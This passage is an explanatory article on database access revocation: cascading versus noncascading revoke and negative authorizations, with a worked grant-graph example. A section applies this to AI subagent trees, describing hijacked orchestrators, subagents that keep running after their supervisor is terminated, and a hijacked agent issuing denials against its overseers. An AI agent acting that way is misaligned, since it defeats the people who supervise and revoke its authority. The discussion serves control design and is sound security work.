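# Noncascading revocation and negative authorizations as alternatives to recursive deletion of grants

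## How grants are passed on and recursively deleted

Access control determines which users may perform which operations on which data in a computer system. In many systems, users can grant rights to one another, so a central administrator doesn't grant them all. The creator of an object controls it, gives colleagues rights on it, and may let them pass those rights on to others. This delegation saves the creator work, but it complicates revocation. When someone in the middle of a chain has to lose a right, there must be a rule for what happens to the rights that person has already passed on.

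When a user who has passed on a privilege loses it, relational databases, which store data as tables, usually delete the grants that user made and every grant that depended on them. This is called cascading revocation, or recursive deletion. Researchers have proposed two alternatives. Noncascading revocation keeps the later grants and puts them under the revoker's name. Negative authorization keeps every grant on record but blocks its use with an explicit denial. Both address particular faults in recursive deletion that show only when one follows a deletion step by step.

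### Grants, the grant option and the grant graph

The scheme goes back to System R, a relational database that IBM's San Jose research laboratory was developing in the 1970s. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976), the creator of a table owns it and at first has sole authority over it, so all grants on the table start with the owner. The owner may grant other users privileges such as reading, inserting, updating or deleting rows. A grant can carry the grant option, which lets the recipient pass the privilege on to others and later withdraw it from them. The database refuses any attempt to pass on a privilege held without the grant option. For example, if X may read a table with the grant option and insert rows without it, X can pass on reading but not inserting.

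Two decades later, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia restated the scheme formally in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997) and built both alternatives on it. A grant, which they call an authorization, is a record with six parts: the subject who receives it, the privilege, the table, the time, the grantor, and a yes or no for the grant option. The record ⟨B, select, T, 20, A, yes⟩ means that at time 20, A gave B the select privilege on table T, which lets B read its rows, and that B may pass the privilege on. The time can come from a counter, since only the order matters. The table owner's privileges count as grants from the system, dated to the table's creation.

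A grant supports a later one if it entitled the later grantor to make it. Bertino and colleagues define grant *a* as supporting grant *b* if both concern the same privilege on the same table, the recipient of *a* is the grantor of *b*, *a* has the earlier timestamp, and *a* carries the grant option. Their running example has eight grants of the select privilege on table T among users A to G, all with the grant option.

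| Grant | Grantor | Recipient | Time | Supporting authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | the system | A (owner) | 10 | none |
| a2 | A | B | 20 | a1 |
| a3 | A | C | 30 | a1 |
| a4 | B | D | 40 | a2 |
| a5 | D | E | 50 | a4 |
| a6 | C | D | 60 | a3 |
| a7 | D | F | 70 | a4 and a6 |
| a8 | E | G | 80 | a5 |

In a graph of the example, where users are points and grants are arrows, the paths split at A and meet at D, who has the privilege from both B and C. The timestamps matter at D because D granted the privilege to E at time 50, before receiving C's grant at time 60. D therefore had the privilege only from B when granting it to E, but from both B and C when granting it to F at time 70.

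A chain is a sequence of grants in which each supports the next and the first comes from the system. In a consistent database, every grant must be at the end of at least one chain. Grant a5 has only one chain (a1, a2, a4, a5), while a7 has two, one through B and one through C. The rule also prevents grants that nobody can remove, because only the user who made a grant can revoke it, and a user who no longer had any authority over the table could not do so.

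### What a cascading revoke deletes

Suppose user *x* revokes privilege *p* on table *t* from user *y*. Bertino and colleagues define the result with two sets, where AS (the authorization state) stands for all the grants on record:

REV = the grants in AS of *p* on *t* that *x* made to *y*

CREV = the grants in AS whose every chain passes through some member of REV

The new state is AS − REV − CREV, where REV holds the grants the revoker asked to withdraw and CREV holds the grants that are deleted as a result.

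When B revokes the select privilege from D, REV contains only a4. The only chain to a5 runs through a4, and the only chain to a8 runs through a4 and a5, so both grants go into CREV. Grant a7 loses its chain through B but keeps the one through C, so it stays. The database deletes a4, a5 and a8 and keeps a1, a2, a3, a6 and a7. E and G can no longer read the table, but F still can.

B's revocation removed B's grant to D but left C's in place, so D, whom B wanted to cut off, still has the privilege and the grant option. E has lost access, even though D, who granted it, could legitimately grant it again a moment later.

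Griffiths and Wade defined revocation this way because they wanted it to produce the state that would have existed if the revoked grant had never occurred. One can find that state by replaying the history of grants in order without the revoked one. Without a4, D does not hold the privilege at time 50, so the database refuses D's grant to E, and E has no privilege to grant to G at time 80. C grants D the privilege at time 60, so D's grant to F at time 70 succeeds. The replay ends with the same five grants as the set definition.

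When a grant is revoked, the user's onward grants should be kept only if some path leads back to the table's creator without passing through the revoked grant. Checking only whether the user still has the privilege from somebody else is not enough, because Griffiths and Wade showed that users could defeat this check by granting in a circle. Suppose A grants a privilege to X, X grants it to Y, and Y grants it back to X. When A revokes it from X, X still appears to have a source in Y, but Y's right came from X.

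System R uses timestamps to avoid tracing every path on every revocation. After removing a grant to a user, the algorithm finds the earliest remaining grant that gives that user the privilege with grant option. It then revokes everything the user passed on before that time and repeats this for each person affected. In the running example, the earliest remaining grant to D is a6, at time 60, so the algorithm revokes the grant D made at 50 and keeps the one D made at 70. E then has no remaining source for the privilege, so the grant to G is revoked too.

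A circle of grants is deleted in the same way. Suppose Y's grant back to X has timestamp 15, and X later grants the privilege to Z. When A revokes the privilege from X, the first pass removes only X's grant to Y, because X's grant to Z came after time 15 and still appears valid. The second pass removes Y's grant back to X. X then has no source for the privilege, so the third pass removes X's grant to Z. Later work corrected details of the System R algorithm but kept its aim.

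A grantor cannot predict what a revocation will do, a consequence that Griffiths and Wade themselves disliked. B cannot see whether D has a second source for the privilege, and whether F keeps access depends on something C did without B's knowledge. They called this "unattractive but acceptable" as long as the grantor does not mind, and proposed labels for grantors who do mind. If B had labeled the grant to D, and D had passed the privilege to F under the same label, B's revocation would have removed F's grant regardless of what C had done. The model of Bertino and colleagues has no labels, so F keeps access.

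In Griffiths and Wade's design, System R checks a user's rights on a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit) and keeps the result until the transaction ends. A revocation made after the check does not affect that transaction. Griffiths and Wade chose this design because they expected access to be frequent and revocation rare, and a full check before every operation would have taken a lot of computing time.

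Databases still offer cascading revocation. Actian's *Restrict versus Cascade* describes it as the default in OpenSQL, and the PostgreSQL 18.3 manual page *REVOKE* lists CASCADE and RESTRICT as the command's two options. In Actian's version, RESTRICT blocks a revocation if any other privilege depends on the one being revoked. This protects E and G, but B's grant to D stays in force until somebody has dealt with the privileges that depend on it.

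### Legitimate work lost, and grants that come back

Bertino and colleagues begin their case for an alternative with the example of a promotion. In many organizations, people's privileges depend on their jobs. When someone changes jobs, an administrator issues new grants and withdraws some of the old ones. The cascade then deletes every grant that the person made in the old job and that has no other support, followed by the grants that depended on those. Someone has to issue them all again. The deletions also invalidate application programs that relied on these grants, as well as views, the named queries through which users see selected parts of a table.

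In the running example, suppose A revokes B's privilege only because B has moved to another department. The revocation deletes grants a2, a4, a5 and a8, and G loses access because of a personnel change three steps up the chain. Bertino and colleagues argue from scenarios like this one but give no figures on how often they occur. Their objection to the cascade also assumes that the earlier grants were sound. If B had been giving outsiders access to the table, A would probably want to delete every downstream grant, which a cascading revoke does with one command. Bertino and colleagues therefore keep cascading revocation in their model and propose that databases also offer a noncascading version, so that the revoker can choose.

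Their other complaint is that deleting a grant does too little to keep a user out. Most databases follow a closed-world rule, refusing any access that no recorded grant permits. A missing grant therefore blocks access only until someone adds one. Where several users can administer the same table, any of them may later grant the privilege to the excluded person, perhaps by mistake, and the database has no record that would stop it.

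The example shows how weak the prohibition is. E has no access after B's revocation, but A, B, C, D and F all hold the privilege with the grant option, and any of them can immediately give it back to E. If C does so, B cannot undo it, because B can revoke only its own grants.

Shutting out D is harder still, because D never lost access. C would have to revoke a6, which would also delete F's grant. If C declined, A could revoke C's grant, and the cascade would then delete a3, a6 and a7, leaving A and B as the only readers of the table. C and F would lose access just to exclude D, and B could still let D back in with a single command. The closed-world rule has no way to record that D must not read T even if another user grants D access, so a negative authorization is used to record this explicitly.

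### Trees of AI subagents

The same structure has reappeared in software built on language models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools to read and edit files, run commands, query databases or call outside services. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* defines subagents as separate agent instances that a main agent can start for focused subtasks. An agent that divides work among subagents is called an orchestrator. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which the orchestrator fixes each subagent's role, instructions, files and model before launching it. The subagent has no access to the orchestrator's conversation and works only with what the orchestrator has supplied.

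An agent that delegates a task also passes on authority. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent inherits most of the main conversation's tools unless its definition narrows them, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. *MS-Eval* (2026) reproduces a system prompt from another agent system, in which subagents similarly receive the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. Subagents can also start their own subagents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once. Its terminal display shows nested subagents as a tree.

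A user who starts an orchestrator is thus in roughly the same position as A in the database example, and an orchestrator with two layers of subagents beneath it resembles D with E and G. If the orchestrator has to lose its authority, because an attacker has hijacked it or because its part of the job is over, the subagents may be halfway through useful work or carrying out the attacker's plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents may keep running unseen after an operator terminates their supervising agent, and recommends that the interruption propagate downwards, much as a cascade does. Revoked rights can also come back, as they can in databases. Claude Code, for example, sets no limit on the total number of subagents over a session, so stopping one does not by itself prevent the main agent from starting another with the same permissions.

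The analogy has limits. A grant in a table does nothing until someone uses it, but an agent's queued jobs and credentials can outlive the process that launched the agent, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Agents also do not always form a tree. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, consider specialist agents that serve several orchestrators at once, as D serves under both B and C.

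In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) pose the old question in a new form: if an agent schedules a data export that it has the right to perform, and the organization then revokes its grant to the agent's manager, should the export go ahead? Under their rules, it should if the agent also has an independent grant from the organization, and otherwise the system must refuse it. Both outcomes occur in the running example when A withdraws B's grant. E loses access because every chain to a5 ran through B, while D keeps access through C.

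## Noncascading revocation: the revoker takes over the grants

In the running example, B's cascading revoke cuts off E and G because the only chain to E's grant runs through the grant that B withdraws. A noncascading revoke builds a second chain before it removes the first. When user *x* revokes a privilege from user *y* this way, *y* loses what *x* had granted, and *x* becomes the grantor of whatever *y* had granted to others under that privilege. Bertino and colleagues proposed the operation at a 1993 conference and formalized it in their 1997 paper.

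A cascading revoke leaves the grants that would exist if *x* had never given *y* the privilege. With a noncascading revoke, the remaining grants are those that would exist if *x* had made *y*'s onward grants directly instead of giving *y* the privilege.

### The set SUP

The definition starts from REV, the grants of privilege *p* on table *t* that *x* made to *y*, and adds one more set:

SUP = a copy, with *x* as grantor, of each grant in AS that some member of REV supports and whose recipient is neither *x* nor *y*

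Each copy keeps the recipient, privilege, table, timestamp and grant option of the original. The database adds the copies to the existing grants, which gives the state AS ∪ SUP, and then runs the ordinary cascading revoke on it. The cascade still deletes every grant without a chain, but the copies provide chains for grants that it would otherwise have deleted.

The condition on recipients prevents two absurd results. Without it, if *y* had granted the privilege back to *x*, the copy would be a grant from *x* to *x*. If *y* had granted it to *y*, the copy would be a grant from *x* to *y*, which would restore the privilege that *x* is withdrawing.

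SUP covers only the grants that *y* made. Grants further down the chain keep their own grantors, because each copy supports them just as the original did.

### Two revocations from D

Suppose B revokes the select privilege from D without cascade. REV contains only a4, the grant B made to D at time 40. That grant supports both of D's onward grants, a5 to E at time 50 and a7 to F at time 70, so SUP contains two copies:

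a5′ = ⟨E, select, T, 50, B, yes⟩

a7′ = ⟨F, select, T, 70, B, yes⟩

The database now holds ten grants and runs the cascade. It deletes a4 and also a5, whose only chain ran through a4. It keeps a8, E's grant to G, because a new chain leads to it from the system through A's grant to B and B's new grant to E. It also keeps a7, D's grant to F, which still has its chain through C. The final state is a1, a2, a3, a5′, a6, a7, a7′ and a8, and F has the privilege from both D and B.

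Nobody, including D, has lost access. C's grant to D is still on record, and a noncascading revoke, like a cascading one, removes only the revoker's own grants.

If C instead revokes the privilege from D in the original eight grants, REV contains only a6, dated 60. a6 supports D's grant to F at time 70, but not D's grant to E at time 50, which D made before receiving anything from C. SUP therefore contains one copy, a7″, which is the grant to F with C as grantor. The cascade deletes only a6, since a7 still has its chain through B. The grant to E stays in D's name, because C takes over only grants that D could have made on C's authority.

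F didn't need the copy to keep access after C's revocation, but needs it if B later revokes the privilege from D with cascade. D then has no source for the privilege, so the database deletes D's grants to E and F and E's grant to G. F can still read the table through C. If C had used a cascading revoke at the start, F would have lost access along with E and G.

In some other definitions, the revoker takes over the grants only when necessary. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, implemented a set of revocation schemes that Hagström and colleagues had classified in 2001. In the scheme closest to the noncascading revoke, called a weak local delete, the revoker reissues the grants only if the person revoked has lost all right to delegate. The university example in *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment*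 (2013) has a similar rule, under which a professor who revokes an assistant's permission must keep the assistant's onward grants valid, but replaces the assistant as grantor only if necessary.

Under the sparing rule, B's revocation from D would not reissue any grants, because D can still delegate on C's authority. B would avoid responsibility for E and F, but their access would then depend on C. If C later revoked the privilege from D with cascade, E, F and G would lose it. Under the 1997 definition, all three would keep it, because B had already become the grantor to E and F.

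### Why the copies keep their old timestamps

B could try to get the same result by hand. Suppose B grants the privilege to E at time 90 and to F at time 91, then revokes it from D with cascade. E and F keep their access without interruption, but G loses access. E granted the privilege to G at time 80, and B's new grant to E can't support that grant because a grant can support only later ones. The database therefore deletes the grant to G, and E has to issue it again. If G had passed the privilege on, G would have to reissue those grants too, as would anyone further down the chain who had passed it on.

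The copy a5′ avoids this because it is dated 50. Like the original, it precedes E's grant to G, so everything below E stays as it was.

The definition prevents a backdated grant from being older than the grantor's own authority. To grant the privilege to D at time 40, B must already have held it with the grant option, and B had held it that way since time 20. Every grant that a4 supports is later than 40, so B's authority predates every copy, and each copy has a chain back to the owner.

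The old dates also keep later revocations predictable. If A afterwards revokes the privilege from B with cascade, the database deletes the copies along with B's own grant, and E and G lose access, as they would have in the original graph. The takeover only keeps them from losing access when D does.

### Views built by the person revoked

A user with access to a table may share part of it through a view. The user who defines a view owns it but doesn't automatically have the right to read it. In the model of Bertino and colleagues, the owner can read the view only with the select privilege on every table it draws on directly, and can grant the view to others only with the grant option on all of them. If the owner loses one of those privileges, the rights on the view may be lost too.

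Views complicate the takeover. Suppose *y* defined a view on *t* and granted a privilege on it to a colleague. To become the grantor, *x* needs that privilege with the grant option, which *x* may never have had. The noncascading revoke gives it to *x* where possible, dated to the view's creation, and makes *x* a co-owner of the view. Otherwise *y* could drop the view and destroy *x*'s new rights on it. The database drops a co-owned view only after every co-owner has asked to drop it.

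In the paper's example, A has given B the select privilege on table T1 with the grant option. B also holds the select privilege on table T2, on which A has no rights. B defines four views and grants privileges on two of them to other users. A then revokes B's privilege on T1 without cascade.

| View | Created | Built on | Granted by B to | Result of A's revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40 | T1 | nobody | B loses access; A gains nothing |
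| V2 | 50 | T1 and T2 | D | B and D lose access |
| V3 | 60 | T1 | nobody | B loses access; A becomes co-owner |
| V4 | 70 | V3 | C | B loses access; A becomes co-owner and the grantor to C |

The procedure first lists the rights A might need, one on each of the four views. It removes the one on V2 because A can't read T2. It then finds only one grant that B made on the remaining views, to C on V4, and reissues it in A's name. A needs a right on V4 to support that grant, and one on V3 because V4 uses V3. Nobody depends on V1, so A receives no right to it.

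D loses its grant because the model requires a grant on a view to have a chain for every path from a base table to that view, and the path from T1 to V2 no longer has one. The paper's example omits D's grant from its list of deleted grants, but the grant must be deleted under the definition.

The revoker's right on each underlying table must be older than the view, so A would have needed access to T2 before time 50. Obtaining rights on T2 just before revoking would be too late. The takeover also fails if A was denied access to one of the underlying tables when B created the view.

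In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini hold that a local revocation, one aimed at a single user, should change nobody else's access. They call this property Locality. The noncascading revoke satisfies Locality on ordinary tables, since the copies replace every chain that the revocation breaks, but it can violate Locality on views, as when D loses access because of how B wrote a query. An administrator who chooses the noncascading revoke to avoid disruption would still have to check for views that combine several tables.

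### Job changes and dependent programs

Noncascading revocation was designed for the case of an employee who changes jobs. In the running example, if A revokes the privilege from B because B has moved to another department, REV contains a2, which supports only B's grant to D. The database reissues that grant with A as grantor and leaves D's grants to E and F and E's grant to G in place, so only B loses access.

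| Revocation | Users who lose access with cascade | Grants reissued without cascade | Users who lose access without cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B revokes from D | E and G | to E and F, from B | nobody |
| C revokes from D | nobody | to F, from C | nobody |
| A revokes from B | B, E and G | to D, from A | B |

Noncascading revocation helps most when the person losing the privilege was its only source for a large part of the graph. When people hold the privilege from several sources, as F does, a cascade may remove little, and a noncascading revoke mainly adds duplicate grants.

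The argument about application programs holds only in part. A program that relies on E's or G's privilege keeps working, because the takeover happens within one operation and E and G never go without a grant. A program that relies on B's own privilege still stops, since the revocation is meant to remove that privilege. So does a program that B ran against a view like V1, which no one else could use. Before moving a key employee, the organization would still have to find such programs and put them under someone else's authority.

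Noncascading revocation also lets the revoker control each grant it takes over separately, which cascading revocation does not. Before the revocation, B could withdraw E's privilege only by withdrawing D's, because only D could revoke D's grant to E. As the new grantor, B can keep E's grant or revoke it.

The SQL committee was considering a similar operation in the early 1990s. Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati (1995), in *Database Security*, noted that a draft of the standard included a noncascading revoke but didn't deal with its consequences. Under SQL:1999, the database instead refuses a revoke without cascade if other grants would have to be deleted, as it does under Actian's RESTRICT.

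### The revoker as grantor of other people's grants

After B's noncascading revoke, the catalog, which is the database's record of grants, shows that B gave E the select privilege at time 50. D actually made that grant, but D's name no longer appears on it. If E misuses the table, an auditor who relies on the catalog will go to B.

Groups make the problem larger. In the model, users can grant privileges on the authority of a group they belong to. Bertino and colleagues give an example in which an owner revokes a privilege from a group after two of its members have each passed it on. The owner becomes the grantor of both members' grants, even though one of those members had the privilege only through the group. An owner who revokes a privilege from a large department could thus take on grants made by dozens of people.

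Bertino and colleagues recognized the accountability problem and suggested that the database could either show the revoker which grants they are about to take over or keep a log of who originally made each one.

Notice lets the revoker review grants before taking them over, but it would cover only the grants that the revoked user made directly, since the revoker takes over no others. When A revokes the privilege from B, the notice would list D but not E, F or G, who keep their access through grants from other users. It also wouldn't include B's reasons for trusting D, which A would need to know before vouching for the grant.

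A log preserves the facts that the catalog loses. Bertino and colleagues said they were still investigating this approach, along with its use for permissions that vary over time. Even with a complete log, B can no longer remove all the grants D made at once after the takeover. Suppose B learns a month later that D had been selling access. If those grants still depended on B's grant to D, a single cascading revoke would remove them. Instead, B must search the log for them and revoke them one by one.

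The revoke command is also too coarse for this cleanup. A request names the revoker, the person revoked, the privilege and the table, and it applies to every grant that matches. If B had also deliberately granted the privilege to F, B would now have two grants to F on record, the original and the one inherited from D. B could tell them apart from the log, but the command would withdraw both, and B would have to reissue the one worth keeping with a new date.

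Reassignment also makes the result depend on who acts first. Suppose A plans to revoke the privilege from B without cascade, while B plans to revoke it from D with cascade. If A acts first, A becomes the grantor to D, B has nothing left to revoke, and E and G keep their access. If B acts first, E and G lose their access, and A has no grant from B to take over. Cramer and Casini found a similar fault in the schemes that Hagström and colleagues had classified. In their example, an owner blocks a user with a denial but preserves that user's onward grant by issuing a replacement in the owner's name. The replacement remains even if the person who granted the user their authority later deletes that grant.

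Cramer and Casini replace the revoked person with a stand-in called a bridge, rather than naming the revoker as grantor. The bridge receives copies of the grants made to and by that person, but it can't grant or revoke anything. In the running example, E's chain would pass through a bridge for D. If someone higher up later withdrew the authority D had relied on, both the bridge and E would lose it. Cramer and Casini prove that their framework gives the same result in either order for the cases where they think order should not matter.

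A bridge also helps with accountability. Its label identifies both the revoker and the person revoked, so E's access remains traceable to D without a separate log. However, B cannot revoke E's grant individually, because B is not its grantor.

### The trusted employee who moves and the distrusted one

None of these remedies helps if the grants themselves were bad. Cramer and colleagues distinguish two reasons for revoking. An employee who moves to another position has done nothing wrong, so it makes sense to keep the permissions that employee granted to others. A user who has abused the privilege is no longer trusted, so it makes sense to delete the permissions that user granted. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, and the paper by Cramer and Casini both open with the same two cases as intuitive motivation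 for having several kinds of revocation. None of the three papers measures how often each case occurs.

The two cases differ in whether the revoker still trusts the user's past grants. A mover's grants were sound when made and presumably still are. A distrusted user may have granted access to accomplices, and a noncascading revoke would let them keep it, with the revoker now recorded as the grantor. An AI orchestrator that has finished its part of a job resembles the mover, and one that an attacker has hijacked resembles the distrusted user.

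A distrusted user can exploit the takeover to keep a privilege. Suppose C had never granted D anything, so that D's only source is B, and suppose E has granted the privilege back to D at time 90. If B revokes from D with cascade, the database deletes D's grant to E and then E's grant to D, so D loses the privilege. If B revokes without cascade, E receives a grant from B dated 50. That grant supports E's grant to D, so D keeps the privilege. Griffiths and Wade designed the cascade to defeat circular grants like these, but reassignment makes them effective again. D needs only one cooperative recipient and some warning of the revocation.

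The revoker often doesn't know which case applies. An employee may leave on good terms and turn out months later to have been careless or dishonest. The noncascading revoke has an advantage here because B can still turn it into a cascade. If B revokes from D without cascade and then revokes from E and F with cascade, the remaining grants are a1, a2, a3, a6 and a7, the same five that B's cascading revoke would have left at the start. B can therefore keep the grants, review them and remove the bad ones later, provided that B hasn't since made separate grants to the same people. Reversing a cascade is much harder, because B would have to rebuild the deleted part of the graph by hand while G and everyone below G waited for others to reissue their grants.

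Noncascading revocation is therefore a reasonable choice when the main risk is interrupted work, but a poor one when it is disclosure, because E and G can read the table throughout the review and revoking their access later can't undo that.

Neither kind of revocation permanently removes B's access, because any user who still holds the grant option can restore it. If A revokes B's access with cascade, A, C, D and F can restore it. Without cascade, E and G can too, because they keep the grant option.

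## Negative authorizations: grants are blocked, not deleted

A negative authorization, or denial, prevents a user from regaining a revoked privilege. While the denial is in force, the user cannot exercise that privilege, regardless of any grants the user has now or receives later.

### Grants and denials side by side

To record denials, Bertino and colleagues add a sign to the six parts of an authorization:

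⟨subject, privilege, sign, table, time, grantor, grant option⟩

In the running example, C's grant to D becomes ⟨D, select, +, T, 60, C, yes⟩. A denial has a minus sign in the third position. Anyone who holds a privilege with the grant option can grant or deny it to others, so a grant can support a denial. A denial never includes the grant option and can't support a grant or another denial.

A denial always covers the whole privilege. If someone denies D the select privilege on T, D can't read T, grant the privilege to others, or revoke it from them. The model doesn't support denying only the grant option, which would let D keep reading T but not grant the privilege to others.

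Bertino and colleagues let a user have both a grant and a denial for the same privilege, with the denial taking precedence. They keep both records because forbidding the combination would force the database to either delete a user's existing grants or refuse the new denial. Some of those grants may come from other users, and only the user who made a grant may revoke it. Refusing the denial would stop its issuer from doing something the issuer has the authority to do.

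A grant is blocked if there is a denial on record with the same recipient, privilege and table. The only exception is a grant made by the system, which means the owner's original authority. Each blocked grant *a* has a blocking time:

bt(*a*) = the later of the time of *a* and the time of the earliest denial that blocks *a*

A grant older than the denial becomes blocked when the denial arrives. A grant made after the denial is blocked from the start.

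The database must also satisfy a new consistency rule: any authorization that a blocked grant supports must be older than the blocking time. A blocked grant therefore continues to support whatever its holder issued before the denial, but nothing issued afterwards.

### B denies D at time 80

The paper's example starts from the five grants left after B's cascading revoke from D, which are a1, a2, a3, a6 and a7. D can still read the table because of C's grant, which B can't revoke. At time 80, B issues a denial, called n1 here:

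n1 = ⟨D, select, −, T, 80, B, no⟩

A's grant to B, dated 20, supports n1. The denial blocks C's grant to D, with a blocking time of 80, so D can no longer read the table or manage other people's access to it.

Suppose C doesn't know about the denial and grants D the privilege again at time 90. The new grant is blocked from time 90, so D can't use the privilege or pass it on. The exclusion is resilient, meaning it holds even after someone grants the same privilege again.

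Only B can lift n1. When B lifts it, the database deletes only that record, because no other authorization depends on a denial. C's grant to D then works again with its original date of 60.

### F keeps the access that D gave

D granted the privilege to F at time 70, ten units before the blocking time. C's grant to D therefore still supports D's grant to F, and F can read the table as before. F also holds the grant option, and the denial does not block F's own grant. F can keep granting the privilege to new users, so the graph below D can continue to grow after D is denied the privilege.

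Bertino and colleagues considered blocking these grants recursively, decided that this "may not be desirable", and left the choice to the issuer. If B also wants to stop F, B must issue a second denial that names F. B must also deny everyone who received the privilege from F, so B must know who they are.

In the original graph of eight grants, when B revoked D's privilege with cascade, E and G lost access and D kept it. If B had instead denied D at time 90 and revoked nothing, the denial would have blocked both grants D had received, from B and from C. D would have lost access, while E, F and G would have kept theirs.

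This is the right result when D alone is the problem, but not when D has been granting access to accomplices. If D were an AI orchestrator hijacked by an attacker, its existing subagents would keep their access to the table, and those with the grant option could grant access to their own subagents.

The denial also stops D from revoking the select privilege from anyone, including F, whose only grant came from D. If F is found to be leaking data while D is suspended, someone else has to act. B can deny F, which blocks F's grant without removing it. To remove it, C can revoke D's privilege. With cascade, this deletes the grants to both D and F. Without cascade, C becomes F's grantor and can then revoke F's access separately. A can also remove F's grant by revoking from C with cascade, but C then loses access too. B could lift the denial so that D can revoke F's grant, but that restores D's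 access.

The table's owner, A, can always revoke the first grant in a chain, even if everyone further along it is blocked, because the model exempts the owner's original authority from blocking. If B could block A, A could not revoke the grant that B's denial depends on, and no one else could revoke it either. A would be locked out of A's own table until B lifted the denial.

### When the issuer of a denial loses authority

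A denial, like a grant, needs a chain back to the owner. B's denial of D therefore depends on B's position, and what happens to it depends on how A deals with B.

| What A does to B | B's denial of D | D's access | Who can lift the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes with cascade | deleted | restored | no denial remains |
| Revokes without cascade | reissued in A's name | still blocked | A |
| Denies B the privilege | unchanged | still blocked | B, after A lifts the denial of B |

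In the cascading case, REV contains A's grant to B. The only chain to n1 runs through that grant, so n1 goes into CREV and the database deletes it. C's grant to D is no longer blocked, and D can read the table, grant the privilege and revoke it, although nobody decided to readmit D. A may have revoked the grant only because B moved to another department, and may never have heard of the denial.

The result follows from Griffiths and Wade's aim of undoing a grant as if it had never occurred. If B had never held the privilege, B could not have denied it to D. This rule is conservative for grants, because deleting an unsupported grant reduces access, but deleting an unsupported denial increases access.

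The same thing happens in the related model in *A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1996), where every authorization is valid only for a set period. In the paper's example, Ann lets Bob read an object from time 50 to 200, and Ellen lets him read it from 80 to 150. Bob passes the right to Chris, who denies it to David from 60 to 70. Ann then withdraws Bob's right from time 60 onwards. Ellen's grant doesn't start until time 80, so between 60 and 80 neither Bob nor Chris has any authority over the object. Chris's denial falls entirely within that gap, so the database deletes it. David has no grant in the example, but if he received one for that period, the denial would no longer stop him from using it.

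Noncascading revocation preserves the denial, as one can check from the definition of SUP. In the signed version of the model, the copies in SUP keep the sign of the original. When A revokes from B without cascade, the revoked grant supports n1, and n1's subject is D, who is neither the revoker nor the person revoked. SUP therefore contains one copy:

n1′ = ⟨D, select, −, T, 80, A, no⟩

The cascade then deletes A's grant to B and the original n1. The copy stays because its chain comes directly from A, so D remains blocked with the same blocking time of 80. A now appears as the denial's issuer and is the only user who can lift it. The accountability problem of noncascading revocation extends to denials. If B had denied D out of spite, A would still become the issuer of that denial, although A could then remove it.

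If A denies B the privilege instead of revoking it, B's denial of D stays in force because it is older than the block on B. This suits a short suspension of B, since nothing B has put in place changes. But during the suspension, B can't lift the denial of D, and A can't lift it directly because A didn't issue it.

A denial that needs to outlast changes of staff should therefore come from the owner, whose authority nobody can revoke. If another user has already denied D access, the owner can add a second denial, and D stays blocked until both are gone.

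### Suspensions, mistakes and exceptions

In *Discretionary Security for Object-Oriented Database Systems*, Lunt (1991) notes that the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computer systems required explicit denial in the higher classes. Bertino and colleagues also argue that a denial can suspend a privilege, which no existing mechanism they knew of could do.

Suppose C wants to suspend D's access for a week, starting from the five grants. If C revokes D's privilege with cascade and grants it again a week later, D and everyone further down who had passed the privilege on must issue their grants again, and D may have to rebuild views. If C uses a denial instead, C adds one record at the start of the week and deletes it at the end. The grants and views keep their original dates, and F never loses access. A mistaken denial can also be undone by deleting its record.

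The benefit is largest for users who have made many grants. Lunt reports that vendors of databases with cascading revocation advised customers to have all their administrators log in under one shared name, because revoking an individual administrator's rights could have far-reaching and unpredictable effects. The shared name avoided the cascade, but nobody could tell which administrator had done what. Under the 1997 model, an organization could keep individual accounts and suspend one administrator with a denial, provided the administrator was not the owner.

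An owner can suspend a group's access in the same way. *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems* (Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati, 1999) describes a table about software projects that all software developers, including consultants, may read. When the table contains private information that the consultants shouldn't see, the owner denies their group access, then lifts the denial once the information is no longer private. The developers' grant stays in place throughout.

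Denials also make it easier to state exceptions. To give everyone in a department except one person access to a table, an administrator can grant the privilege to the department's group and deny it to that person. Without denials, the administrator must grant it individually to each of the other members and to everyone who joins later. In the 1997 model, a group's grant can be blocked for some members and remain usable by the rest. A denial to a group applies to all its members, including those who join later.

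However, these exceptions work in only one direction. A denial always takes precedence, so an administrator can't deny a table to a whole group and then let one member read it.

### Who may deny whom

Bertino and colleagues concede that their rule may be too permissive, because any user with the grant option can deny access to anyone except the table's creator. A user can even deny access to the person who granted them the privilege, or to someone further up the chain.

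In the running example, suppose D learns that B is planning a denial and denies B first, at time 75. This blocks B's grant, so B can't issue n1 at time 80. D keeps access and B loses it because D acted sooner. Only the issuer of a denial can lift it, so A can't lift D's. If A retaliates by denying D, D loses access too, but D's denial of B remains in force and D can no longer withdraw it.

The simplest repair is for C to revoke D's privilege without cascade, which makes C the issuer of the denial of B, and then lift that denial. If C refuses, A can revoke C's privilege with cascade. This deletes the denial of B, but C and F lose access.

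A can avoid cutting off F by taking more steps. A first revokes the privilege from C without cascade and becomes the grantor to D. A then revokes it from D without cascade and becomes the grantor to F and the issuer of the denial of B. Finally, A lifts the denial and grants C the privilege again.

A hijacked agent with the grant option could use the same power against the agents or people supervising it, except the owner. Bertino and colleagues suggest separating the right to issue denials from the right to issue grants, so that an organization could let fewer people issue denials, but they left this distinction out of their model.

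### Access checks and the problem with views

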